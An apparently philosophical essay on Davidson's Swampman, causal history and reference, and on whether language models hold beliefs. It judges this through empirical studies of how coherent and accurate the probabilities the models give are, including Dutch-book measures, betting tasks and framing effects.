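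*Representation and Interpretation* contains a shorter version of the Swampman story, with a rotten log. Davidson says there that it would be hard to explain why such an object wouldn't have thoughts and feelings, but adds in brackets that it wouldn't have them. His reason is that it hasn't learnt anything yet, not that its origin is strange. He holds that a thought about "stars or squid or sawdust" has to trace back causally to samples of those things. In a note to the 1987 version, he says that an object created by accident could think, and that Swampman needs time to acquire a history.

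Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, uses an idea from Roderick Chisholm to explain what Swampman lacks. Some properties are rooted outside the time at which a thing has them. For example, nobody can be divorced today without having existed before today. Leclerc argues that remembering one's father, recognising a friend and knowing what a word means are properties of this kind. Swampman has no past, so he has none of them, whatever his brain is like.

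This is plausible for remembering and recognising, but less so for believing. Suppose Swampman says "I'm thirsty", reaches for a glass of water and drinks it. We would normally explain this by saying that he wanted a drink and believed there was water in the glass. Leclerc asks how we can explain what Swampman does when he first comes out of the swamp if he has no such attitudes. He also asks how Swampman could intend to use words he never learnt in new sentences he doesn't understand.

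Leclerc concludes that the story is implausible, because someone without the right attitudes couldn't use language so creatively. But Swampman is a physical duplicate of Davidson, so his mouth and hands should do whatever Davidson's would have done. If explaining this behaviour requires attitudes, it seems more natural to conclude that Swampman has them.

Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. Two people's skin may be in the same condition, but if the sun burned one and a lamp burned the other, only the first is sunburnt. Similarly, he thought, two people's brains may be in the same condition although their thoughts differ, because the conditions have different causes. Leclerc objects that thoughts, unlike skin, are about things. The comparison also raises a problem about explanation, since both burns hurt and both people will avoid a hot bath for the same reason. If Swampman's inner state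 explains why he reaches for the glass just as well as Davidson's inner state explained why Davidson did, we need a reason to call only one of those states a belief.

Davidson's reason was that the most basic beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them. He also used this claim to argue that most of them must be true. Nothing has regularly caused Swampman's states yet, so on this view they aren't about anything. Someone who accepts that argument can't simply dismiss the Swampman case.

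However, she could amend the principle so that what a state is about depends on what *would* regularly cause it, now and in future. Water would regularly cause the state that sends Swampman to the glass, so he could have beliefs about water from his first minute. This version would still make most basic beliefs true, but it couldn't separate dogs from cogs, since either animal would make the man in Putnam's argument say "dog". We would have to say that his word covers both, which seems a minor drawback, since he couldn't tell them apart anyway.

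### Two things that behave alike

Swampman is a problem for any attempt to judge machines by their behaviour. An interpreter who knew everything he would say and do in any circumstances could easily attribute to him largely consistent and true beliefs about houses, friends and philosophy. If Davidson is right that Swampman has no beliefs, she would be wrong. So being interpretable from present behaviour can't be sufficient for having beliefs, and the stronger form of Davidson's criterion fails unless the interpreter also takes the past into account.

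Davidson was willing to let an interpreter use a machine's history as evidence. He wrote that an artefact's mind, if it has one, can be understood, but that this takes longer because the interpreter has to observe some of the artefact's history instead of inferring it. All this evidence is still available from the outside. But a behavioural test normally consists of giving something a task and judging it by its response. If history matters in this way, two machines could give the same response to every task and deserve different verdicts.

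It is also hard to see how time would give Swampman's words meaning. According to Davidson, he means nothing when he says "dog" to the neighbour's dog on his first day. A year later he has met a hundred dogs but learnt hardly anything about dogs from them, because he responded to them perfectly from the start. If meeting them is enough to give his word a meaning, the history seems to be a formality. If his ability to respond to dogs has to come from meeting them, he will never mean dog by "dog", although he might mean something by the name of a puppy he met last week. Davidson's remark that Swampman only needs time suggests that Davidson would have accepted the first option.

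Copies of a language model raise similar questions. Once engineers have trained a model, they can copy its parameters onto thousands of computers, none of which has been through the training. The copies aren't quite in Swampman's position, though, because he resembles Davidson by coincidence, whereas their parameters come from an original that got them through training.

Davidson may have thought that copying can pass on a history. He imagines a builder who copies a real person molecule by molecule, and he says that the builder might know everything about the copy's physical make-up without knowing what it thinks or feels. He seems to assume that the copy thinks, though he doesn't say how long it has existed. If he meant that a copy inherits the original's history, he needed to explain why a computer doesn't inherit its engineer's history with dogs. He could say that a copy receives the states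 that dogs helped to shape, while the computer receives only a rule written by someone who has those states.

### Kuczynski's argument

Kuczynski thinks that Davidson was right about the importance of causal ties for some thoughts, but drew the wrong conclusion about thinking in general. He argues as follows:

1. Some thoughts depend on causal ties. In a version of another of Putnam's thought experiments, John and Twin-John are alike molecule for molecule. John sees Bob, Twin-John sees Bob's double, and they have exactly the same visual sensation. John can now think about Bob, while Twin-John can think only about the double. The only relevant difference is in what caused the sensation.
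2. A machine could behave like John without having his ties. Robo-John says and does whatever John would, but he came together by chance in a sandstorm. When he says "Plato was wise", he isn't referring to Plato, because nothing connects him with Plato.
3. A brain in a vat lacks these ties too. Kuczynski means a brain just like a normal person's that receives the same signals from its nerves, although they have different sources outside it. It can't think about Socrates or water. But it can dream, and someone who dreams about goblins is thinking, even though there are no goblins for her to have met.
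4. We can have some concepts without meeting examples. To have the concept of a leg, it is enough to know what legs do. If you discovered that you were a brain in a vat, you would conclude that your concept of Plato was empty, but not that your concept of a leg was.
5. General claims need no particular object. "Toonces is chasing Fido" is about a certain cat and a certain dog. "One four-legged creature is chasing another" is an existential proposition, which says only that there are things of a certain description, and nobody needs a connection with Toonces to understand it.
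6. So a thing that lacks causal ties can't think about certain objects, but it may still be able to think.

He adds that a brain in a vat could be as good at mathematics as anyone. If Einstein had a twin in a vat, many of the twin's thoughts would have gaps where Einstein's were about real things, but nobody would call the twin stupid.

Kuczynski agrees with Davidson that behaving like a thinker isn't enough to make a machine one, and he doesn't claim that Turing's machine thinks. He argues that if it doesn't think, its lack of causal ties is not the reason. He believes Davidson wrongly supposed that concepts *consist in* causal connections when they only sometimes *involve* them, although he concedes in a note that Davidson may never have said this explicitly.

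### What Davidson actually claimed

In *Turing's test*, Davidson concludes that the interrogator can't tell whether the machine thinks, and he says that nothing in his argument suggests that a computer might not think. Kuczynski instead presents him as concluding that Robo-John doesn't think, and that Turing is therefore wrong. Kuczynski's argument hardly affects Davidson's actual conclusion, which is about the interrogator's evidence. A machine without causal ties might be able to think about legs and numbers, but the interrogator would still have to find out whether it does.

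Mathematics may be an exception. Davidson's interrogator wants to see how the machine's words are connected with things, but there is no object she could watch it respond to when it says "seven" or "prime". The machine could, however, type a proof that there are infinitely many primes, find the mistake in the interrogator's own proof, and explain why her correction doesn't work either. We also rely mainly on how a human mathematician uses "prime" in arguments to find out what she means by it. So a typed conversation leaves out much less of the evidence for what the machine means by "prime" than for what it means by "dog" or "Turin". The interrogator may still suspect that a programmer supplied the answers.

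Davidson also made the constitutive claim. He wrote in his essay on Turing that "thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort", and he denied that Swampman has any thoughts. This is the claim that Kuczynski's argument applies to. Kuczynski acknowledges in a note that the story of a machine formed by chance comes from another of Davidson's publications.

In the typed test, Davidson needs to show only that the interrogator can't see how the machine's words are connected with the world. When he brings the machine into the open, she can see those connections, but he still thinks she may not know whether it means anything. That extra doubt depends on the constitutive claim. If Kuczynski is right, she might not know whether the machine is talking about dogs or cogs, but she needn't therefore doubt that it thinks.

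### Davidson's reply from holism

Davidson would probably have begun his reply with the example of the leg. Knowing what legs do means knowing that they hold up a body and let it walk. This requires the concepts of a body, of holding something up and of walking, and each of these requires others. Defining "leg" by its function therefore shows how the concept depends on other concepts, but leaves unexplained how any of them comes to be about anything.

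Davidson didn't think that every word needs its own causal history. A person can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, or learn from books what a guanaco is (a relative of the llama). But she explains "guanaco" to herself with words like "animal" and "neck", and Davidson thought that such explanations have to end in words she learnt by dealing with things. If he was right, she could lose any single causal tie between a word and a thing, and probably a great many, and still think, but it doesn't follow that she could lose them all. Kuczynski's examples of Plato, Bob and water show that we can lose particular topics of thought, and Davidson could agree with all of them.

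Kuczynski anticipates this reply. He allows that our thinking may depend so heavily on causal ties that nothing propositional would be left without them. But he thinks this would only show that intelligence isn't the ability to deal with propositions, since a brain in a vat plainly has intelligence. So his case depends on the claim that a brain in a vat is intelligent.

### Which brain, and which vat?

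Whether the brain counts against Davidson depends on its past.

If a surgeon removed the brain from a philosopher yesterday, it has a full history of contact with legs, dogs and water, and perhaps also with Socrates, through books and teachers. Davidson could readily say that it thinks. He could say the same of Kuczynski's dreamer, who has never met a goblin but has met many people and seen many ugly faces.

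If the brain has always been in the vat, and a computer feeds it signals in regular patterns, Davidson could also say that it thinks. Like the person whom a trickster has misled since birth, it would have mostly true beliefs about whatever regularly causes its experiences. Those causes may be states of the computer rather than what we call legs, so the brain has causal ties, though not the ones we have. Kuczynski seems to describe such a brain, since he says that it receives the same signals as a normal one.

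To test the claim that thought requires a history, we need to consider a brain that formed by chance a moment ago and has had no regular interaction with anything. Such a brain is like Swampman without the body. Kuczynski would say that it obviously thinks, but Davidson denied that Swampman thinks, so Kuczynski can't assume that the brain does without begging the question against him.

Kuczynski may still be right about Swampman. Many people find it harder to believe that Swampman has no thoughts than that Davidson made a mistake about causes, and they are entitled to argue from what they find more certain. Although Davidson invented Swampman, he distrusted arguments from what we would say in situations that never arise, and said his view rested on how people actually learn and interpret language.

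The brain example may be convincing partly because the brain seems conscious. We can easily imagine what its dream would be like, and anything that dreams is clearly different from a rock. But Davidson could accept that the brain has experiences and deny that it has beliefs. Leclerc describes Swampman as a conscious being with sensations who has never learnt what his words mean. We also can't simply extend our conclusions about the brain to a computer, because we credit the brain with dreams for being just like the brains of people who dream, and no computer is like that.

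### The dilemma about rationality

Kuczynski draws a more general conclusion. People usually think of rationality as the ability to see how propositions bear on one another, for instance that one follows from another or makes it more likely. If something without causal ties can be rational, he thinks, at least one of two things must be true:

- Rationality is the ability to see how purely existential propositions bear on one another. These mention no particular object or kind of object in space and time, so a thing without causal ties could grasp them.
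- Rationality isn't a matter of handling propositions at all.

The first option leaves very little for rationality to apply to. "One four-legged creature is chasing another" doesn't mention Toonces, but it still mentions creatures and legs. Kuczynski needs the leg to be definable by its function, and everything in that definition to be definable the same way, until no kinds of physical thing are left. He isn't certain what would remain, but he suggests the principles of mathematics and logic. Most of us would not consider a person very rational if they were good at mathematics and logic but couldn't see that a wet pavement is evidence of rain.

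To support the second option, Kuczynski cites Kripke's Pierre, who contradicts himself without reasoning badly. But Kuczynski doesn't say what else rationality could be, and Pierre's case doesn't show it.

One could try to fill the gap by saying that rationality lies in how a thing's states lead to one another, whatever they are about. Einstein and his twin in the vat go through the same steps, so if Einstein's form a good argument, perhaps the twin's do too, even though some of the twin's words refer to nothing. Similarly, we can check that an argument about Blick and Florp is valid without knowing what they are. On this view, a machine's conversation could show that it was rational in one respect before anyone knew whether it had beliefs about Turin. Davidson would object that the steps are only marks until they are about something, but the dispute would then be about how to use the word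 "rational".

Davidson doesn't have to choose either option, because the dilemma arises only for someone who accepts that a thing with no causal history can be intelligent, and he did not accept this.

### What a language model's training supplies

Unlike Robo-John, language models didn't come together by chance. They also differ from the brain in the vat, which has vivid experiences but no ties to dogs or water. A model trained on human text is tied in some way to dogs and water through the people who wrote about them, but as far as anyone knows it has no experiences.

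*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) argues that a thing could think without being able to sense anything, although what it could think would be significantly limited. This is close to Kuczynski's conclusion, but sensing is different from having a causal history, so someone could deny that thought requires senses and still agree with Davidson that thoughts about dogs must trace back to dogs. The paper does not argue directly that language models think.

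If a model also trains on pictures, its words about dogs seem to trace back to dogs. A photograph of a dog exists because light from a dog reached a camera, and Davidson didn't think the details of the sense organs mattered. Someone who had seen hundreds of dogs in photographs, but never one in the street, could surely think about dogs.

Davidson's wording in *Representation and Interpretation* leaves it unclear whether a model that has learnt only from text has the causal history he requires for thought. In one sentence, he requires that a thought about squid "somehow" trace back causally to samples of squid. If a biologist encounters squid and writes about them, a model that learns from her writing seems to meet this requirement. Two sentences later, he asks for a history of causal interactions with objects of the same sort, and a model that has only read about squid has had no such interactions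 with them.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), like Cappelen and Dever, think that an indirect connection through the natural history of the training text may be enough for reference. They apply the same rule to people. A student who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by name if she belongs to a community that uses the name for him. If a model belongs to that community too, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

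Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that this leaves out a condition. According to Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, someone who borrows a name from other people has to intend to use it for the same thing they do. A parrot that picks up "Peano" from a lecture hasn't borrowed the name in this sense. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes a similar condition to Putnam and recommends experiments on whether models can defer to human speakers as he and Kripke required.

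In one such experiment, a doctor might tell the model that it has been using the word "arthritis" too broadly, and a passer-by might tell it that arthritis is a kind of fish. If the model follows the doctor, ignores the passer-by and then uses "arthritis" correctly in new cases, it is behaving like someone who wants to use the word as competent speakers do. It might only be imitating the many examples in its training text of people deferring to doctors, but that becomes less likely as the cases become more varied.

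Kripke's condition is reasonable for names that one speaker picks up from another, but it can't explain how a speaker first comes to mean anything. The intention it requires, to use a word as others do, is itself a thought about a word and other people, so it needs content of its own. Toddlers also presumably learn "dog" before they can form any such intention.

For Davidson, the explanation has to end in direct contact, and a text-only model has had direct contact only with text. If its most basic thoughts are about whatever regularly causes them, they might be about words and sentences, just as the thoughts of the brain in the vat might be about states of a computer. To show that they are about dogs, one would need a reason to trace their causes past the text to the animals.

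*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also argues that a causal chain alone is not enough to explain reference. It reports a stricter proposal by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière, which doesn't require direct contact with the world but sets two conditions. A system's inner states must carry information about the thing referred to, and the system's history must have given those states the function of carrying it. A heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive.

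The second condition is harder for a text-only model to meet. Suppose training produces an inner state that tracks whether a passage is about dogs or cats. Training preserves this state because it helps the model predict the next word. If every sentence in the training text said that dogs have six legs, the model would do best by predicting "six", and it would have no contact with actual dogs that could correct the error. So as long as the model is trained only to predict text, such states seem to have the function of carrying information about text.

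Later training can change this. When people rate a model's answers, someone who has seen dogs will mark "Dogs have six legs" as wrong, and the facts about dogs then affect the model through her judgement. Engineers can also let a model attempt tasks, such as booking flights, and reward it when it succeeds. If they reward it only when the traveller really has a seat on the plane, its inner states come to depend on successful bookings as well as sentences about bookings. It would then have a history with bookings much like a new travel agent's, and a better claim to mean something by "booking" than by "dog".

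Even if a model's words refer, the model may have no beliefs, just as a photocopier has none. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* also points out that the ability to refer doesn't imply communicative intentions, such as intending to assert something or to deceive someone.

Davidson thought we have no basis for guessing how a computer came to behave as it does unless someone tells us or we watch it for long enough. With a language model, the engineers could tell the interpreter, for example, whether it learnt from pictures, who rated its answers, and which tasks it was rewarded for. She has no such record for a human stranger. But she can't get this record by questioning the model, because it might describe its training wrongly or repeat what other people have written about models like it.

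## Evidence from the consistency and truth of answers

Davidson required a believer to be largely consistent and largely right, but he never explained how to measure either. Researchers can now put thousands of questions to a language model in a day and count its contradictions and mistakes. It is less clear how a result such as "consistent in 94 per cent of cases" bears on whether the model has beliefs.

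### Four checks

There are four common ways to check a machine's answers against one another:

| Check | Example | Lapse |
|---|---|---|
| The same question reworded | "Is the 8:30 to Turin on time?" and "Will the 8:30 to Turin leave as scheduled?" | Yes to one and no to the other |
| A statement and its negation | "Turin is in Italy" and "Turin is not in Italy" | Accepting both |
| Linked statements | Turin is north of Genoa, Genoa is north of Pisa, Turin is north of Pisa | Accepting the first two and denying the third |
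| Probabilities that must add up | The chances that a flight leaves early, on time or late | Giving them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, which make 1.2 |

A machine that said yes to every question would pass the first check but fail the second, so a tester should use several checks together.

Checking whether a machine's linked statements are consistent comes closest to testing what Davidson's holism requires of beliefs. But the machine may seem to contradict itself only because, like Kripke's Pierre, it doesn't know that two names stand for one place. The tester should rule this out before she counts a contradiction.

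Asking a machine for probabilities reveals conflicts between its answers that yes-or-no questions miss. The tester also doesn't need to know the outcome. If the questions are about a flight, for example, she can check whether the probabilities add up correctly before it leaves.

### Two tickets

Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.60 to the Turin flight leaving late and 0.55 to its not leaving late. One ticket pays a dollar if the flight leaves late, and another pays a dollar if it doesn't. If the system will pay the expected value of each ticket, calculated from its own probabilities, it buys the first for 60 cents and the second for 55 cents, or $1.15 in all. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the system gets back $1.00 and loses 15 cents whether or not the flight leaves late.

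A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a gambler can make one against a finite set of probabilities exactly when they are incoherent, meaning that no single assignment obeying the rules of probability could contain them all. The system would also lose money if its two figures instead added up to only 0.85, because it would sell both tickets for 85 cents in total and then have to pay out a dollar.

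On Davidson's view, this lapse doesn't by itself show that the system has no beliefs about the flight. An observer can call it a lapse only because she takes the two statements to be about the same flight and to exclude each other, which she judges from the rest of what the system says. If it also says that a flight can't be both late and not late, advises a passenger with a tight connection to allow for a delay, and lowers one of its figures when she points out the conflict, she would do best to conclude that it thinks a delay about as likely as not and is careless with numbers. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, similarly allow that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully obey the rules of probability.

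But if the system always treated "late" and "not late" as unrelated, so that nothing it learnt about delays affected what it said about punctual departures, she would have no reason to read 0.60 as its confidence in a delay.

### How well models' probabilities fit together

Early studies tested language models that are now well out of date and found that they made many of the mistakes people make. Binz and Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3 was misled by some of the problems psychologists had used to test people, and Zhu and Griffiths reported in 2024 that several models' probability judgments broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human judgments.

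*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the Dutch book to measure how incoherent a model is. Andrews and Sarkar showed fifteen models 60 days of a company's share returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked 14 questions about these ranges and their combinations. They asked each question in a fresh session, so a model couldn't see its other answers. They then calculated the largest profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's figures, per dollar of total stake. The system with the two tickets would score 0.075, because it loses 15 cents on two one-dollar tickets.

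The average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Several newer and more powerful models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in between. In one particularly inconsistent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 40.00 per cent to a small fall in the share price, 38.33 per cent to a small rise, and 81.67 per cent to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33 per cent.

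GPT-OSS-120B did much better than the ticket buyer, but irrelevant remarks easily disturbed its answers. They became significantly less coherent when the person asking added "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Some other irrelevant remarks, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent, had a much larger effect. If the model has beliefs about the shares, the remark about coffee affects them without being a reason to change them, much as Davidson described irrationality in people. If it has no such beliefs, the remark is just interference. The experiment doesn't show which description is right, but the first would be harder for an interpreter to defend if every passing remark had such an effect.

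Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set models a harder problem, in which they had to reason about something that nobody had told them. For example, a website reports that the Turin flight is cancelled, and its past record suggests that it is probably careful. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the website's being careful. It gives the cancellation 0.9 if the website is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. It should then give the cancellation itself a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. This is an instance of the law of total probability:

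P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Here X is the cancellation, z stands for each possibility in turn (careful or careless), and P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is true.

Potash asked seven models for the separate probabilities in separate sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from what its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the average gap was equivalent to about nine points when the probabilities were near one half. Nearly all the models passed the simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to one. So the best current models would rarely buy both tickets, and most of their remaining inconsistencies arise when they have to combine several judgments.

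### Whether the fault is in the beliefs

An inconsistent answer may come from an inconsistent belief, or only from expressing a consistent belief unsteadily. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while many of Gemini's persisted. GLM resembles someone whose estimates vary around a fairly consistent opinion. Gemini is more like someone whose settled opinions conflict, so asking it again wouldn't make its answers consistent.

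Researchers also have more than one way to find out what probability a model gives to an answer. They can ask it to write a number, or read off the probability it computes for "Yes" as its next word. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that a model has no single probability for an answer, and that the most probable option for its first word may not be the answer it would go on to write. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that incoherent reports may reflect either incoherent beliefs or a method that doesn't capture the model's beliefs accurately.

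As with "gavroo", the interpreter has to work out two things together, in this case what the model believes and how it turns beliefs into numbers. If the numbers seem inconsistent, she can always attribute this to how the model produces them and not to its beliefs, but at some point such explanations become less plausible than inconsistent beliefs.

How coherent a model's answers are also depends on whether the questions are asked in separate sessions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models often broke basic rules of probability when the questions came in different conversations, but that the stronger models were mostly coherent within a single one. Andrews and Sarkar likewise found that GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when they asked it all 14 questions at once.

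Even if a model in a single conversation gets its second answer by subtracting its first probability from one, it must recognise that the second statement is the negation of the first. People do the same when they remember what they have just said. Answers from separate sessions are more like the conflicting beliefs that Davidson thought a person could hold by keeping them apart. An interpreter should therefore be more troubled by a contradiction within a conversation than by one between sessions, if the model does not acknowledge the conflict when she shows it both answers.

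### People on the same questions

People show how much incoherence is compatible with having beliefs. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions about politics that many people had already answered. The people broke the rules of probability in several ways. GPT-5 sometimes rated a combination of two events as more probable than one of them, as most of the students did in the Linda experiment, but never as more probable than both. The probabilities it gave for an event and its negation added up to almost exactly one. Huang and colleagues had found in 2025 that people broke this rule even when the relevant questions were almost next to each other.

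According to earlier research that *Beyond Calibration* summarises, people are fairly consistent when they judge a hypothesis and its negation, giving them probabilities that add up to about one. But when they judge three or more possibilities that cover every case, the total is usually more than one. For example, someone might give 40 per cent to each of three candidates in an election that one of them must win.

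If such lapses ruled out belief, most people would have no beliefs about politics. A tester who cites them as evidence that a machine lacks beliefs therefore needs to show that the machine's lapses are worse than ours, or of a different kind.

GPT-5's better score doesn't give it a better claim to beliefs than a person has. A spreadsheet that subtracts the first probability from one to get the second will never lose money on the two tickets. A system that gave 0.5 to every statement and its negation would pass the same check while having no opinion about anything. Because of this possibility, Imannezhad and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's forecasts differed sensibly between candidates.

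### Saying one thing and betting another

An interpreter also wants to know whether a machine acts on what it says. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, using questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 and the market's odds, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the market gives it 0.5, the model should bet on the event, because the bet is underpriced by the model's own estimate.

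The models bet on the side their own probabilities favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against their own probabilities more than half the time. But most of the models could handle betting itself. In a warm-up with a fair coin, where the market wrongly put the chance of heads at 25 or 75 per cent, all but one always chose the profitable side.

Some of the mismatches may have arisen because the models bet on whichever outcome they thought likelier. A model that gives an event 0.7 when the market gives it 0.9 should bet *against* it, because the price is too high, but a model making this mistake would bet on it. The coin wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since neither side of a fair coin is likelier. Such a model would be a poor gambler, but its bets would still reflect its stated beliefs. The models might instead have treated the market's odds as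 evidence and changed their minds, but this is less likely, because a model that moves from 0.7 towards the market's 0.5 should bet less on the event, not bet against it.

Two other experiments by Pal and colleagues did not involve gambling. In one, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that always gave the right answer. They generally searched more often when they were less confident, but for some models confidence made almost no difference. In the other, the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong. A sensible believer gives up doubtful answers more readily than confident ones, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, although they had bet badly. An interpreter who knew only their bets would think their stated confidence meant very little, but she would take it more seriously if she knew instead how they responded to being challenged. She therefore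 needs to see several kinds of action before she decides that a machine doesn't mean what it says.

All seven models are old by now. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, most of them more recent, and described the same decision in different ways. In one set of cases, a model had to decide whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. It might receive any of these instructions:

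- Recommend the test if the probability of disease is above one third.
- Treat missing a case as twice as bad as testing a healthy person.
- Take or refuse a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

Anyone who is neutral about risk would make the same decisions under all three descriptions. The weaker models' decisions depended on the description, and they often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined closely. They point out that caution about bets may also be ordinary dislike of risk, which isn't obviously irrational.

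Smolin and Wilder think that even the weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, because their decisions in all three versions vary with something like confidence. These models may not hold their beliefs as probabilities. As in Davidson's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit, a model may use a different scale from ours. It may rank patients sensibly from least to most likely to be ill, yet say "60 per cent" where we would say 40. An interpreter who took its numbers at face value would find many inconsistencies that come from the difference in scale. She could rely much more on the numbers from the most capable models, since one stated probability was a good guide to their other answers.

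### What true answers show

A language model that answers most factual questions correctly seems to satisfy the other half of Davidson's criterion, but it could give those answers without believing them. Most of what it says about Turin comes from text by people who were trying to tell the truth, so a program that merely reproduced their sentences would also get most answers right. A printed encyclopaedia has no beliefs, yet it contains more true sentences about Italy than a travel agent could produce.

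True answers help the interpreter decide what the machine's words mean, if they mean anything. To mark "Turin is in Piedmont" as correct, she has to read it as English. If she read "Turin" as the name of Milan instead, many of the machine's answers would become false, so its accuracy supports the ordinary reading. Davidson intended the principle of charity to be used this way, to choose between interpretations. But the machine's accuracy doesn't show that a thinker produced the words.

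*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests a model on a fact together with neighbouring facts, and treats success on all of them as evidence of a structured belief rather than an isolated right answer. For example, a model that says Turin is in Italy should also be able to say what currency a visitor needs there and which countries she could reach by driving west. This is a better test than a quiz of unconnected facts, but an encyclopaedia contains the neighbouring facts too. The interpreter should therefore also ask questions whose answers nobody has written down, such as whether a passenger who lands in Turin at 9:40 can get to a meeting in Genoa at 10:30.

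Even excellent answers of this kind don't cover the basic beliefs that Davidson's argument was mainly about, such as the belief that the coffee is ready. A score on geography questions doesn't show whether a machine is right about what is in front of it. To check that, the interpreter needs the cups and live flight records from the earlier experiments.

Consistency and truth usually go together. Andrews and Sarkar's more coherent models tended to make more accurate forecasts, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Potash found that, within each model, the answers that fitted badly with the others tended to be further from the truth. This is partly to be expected, because when two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong.

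Consistency and truth do not always go together. Bayes' theorem is the rule for how far new evidence should change a probability, given what one already thinks. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models followed it more closely, at least before the further training that turns them into assistants. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some methods gave almost exactly the changes that Bayes' theorem requires. Others followed rougher rules, which often led to better results on the tasks. The study measures how models change their probabilities, not whether those probabilities add up at any one time, although Smolin and Wilder cite it as showing that models break the axioms of probability.

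Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong. A traveller who trusts a broken departures board will miss her flight if she reasons perfectly from what it displays, but may catch it if she fails to draw all the consequences. Davidson's criterion requires both consistency and truth, but doesn't specify which matters more when a machine can improve one only by making the other worse.

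### Confident invention

Language models sometimes produce made-up claims that are worded as confidently as true ones. A traveller might ask for the number of the first flight to Turin on Tuesday and get a number that no airline uses. Does the model then have a false belief about the flight?

She could ask again in several new conversations. If the machine gives a different number each time, it is probably guessing and has no belief about the number. If it always gives the same wrong number, a false belief is more plausible, especially if an old timetable would explain the error.

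Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. With people, she can often identify these sentences because a sincere speaker rarely makes up detailed answers. She can identify them less reliably with a machine that invents answers, because it may phrase a sentence as an assertion without holding it true.

A model's stated confidence can help to separate the two. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' confidence is often a useful guide to whether they are right, but that they keep answering even when mistakes are penalised so heavily that they would do better to decline. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model it tested was overconfident about succeeding at tasks, though most predicted their successes better than chance. So at least some invented answers seem to come from a tendency to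 answer regardless of doubt.

A tester who counts every wrong answer as a false belief will therefore make the machine look more mistaken than it is. But she also has to leave out lucky guesses, which make it look better informed than it is. Some invented answers are harder to excuse. If the machine invented the contents of a file it had just read, or kept describing a cup on an empty table, it would be wrong about the kind of thing Davidson thought a believer must mostly be right about.

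### Most of which answers?

Because there is no way to count a machine's beliefs, a tester can only count its answers to the questions she happens to ask. Suppose it gets 99 per cent of questions about capital cities right and 50 per cent of questions about train connections. It would score about 94 per cent on a test with 900 questions about capitals and 100 about trains, but about 55 per cent if she reversed the proportions. The machine is the same in both cases, and neither set of questions is the correct sample of its beliefs.

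How consistent a model appears also depends on the test. *OptimismBench* (2026) put two kinds of probability question to five models. The first tested whether they rated a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts, which they did in 0 to 10 per cent of cases. The second tested whether their probabilities moved in the right direction as some quantity in the question increased, and they got this wrong in about 28 to 33 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes of the first kind but got 29 per cent of the second kind wrong, so it would have looked perfectly coherent on the first test alone.

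Andrews and Sarkar's measure depends on which questions are asked. Adding a question may increase the profit that a gambler can guarantee, by giving him a new bet, but it can never reduce that profit, because he can ignore the question and make his old bets. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about how two companies' shares would move together, GPT-OSS-120B's answers became less coherent. A model that seems consistent in 14 answers may therefore seem inconsistent in 14,000. The same is true of people, though nobody has questioned them at such length.

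A tester who wants to know whether a machine has beliefs about flights should ask mostly about flights and related topics, and give more weight to failures that would make its other answers about flights hard to understand. But these are judgments about what matters to having a belief, so she can't get them from the score.

### Training for the test

Engineers can also train a machine to be consistent. Potash describes a plan by the research organisation LawZero to penalise a system during training when its probabilities conflict, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest that the gambler's guaranteed profit could serve as a training signal. Consistency learned this way can still be genuine. Parents and teachers correct children who contradict themselves, and we still regard the children's later beliefs as their own.

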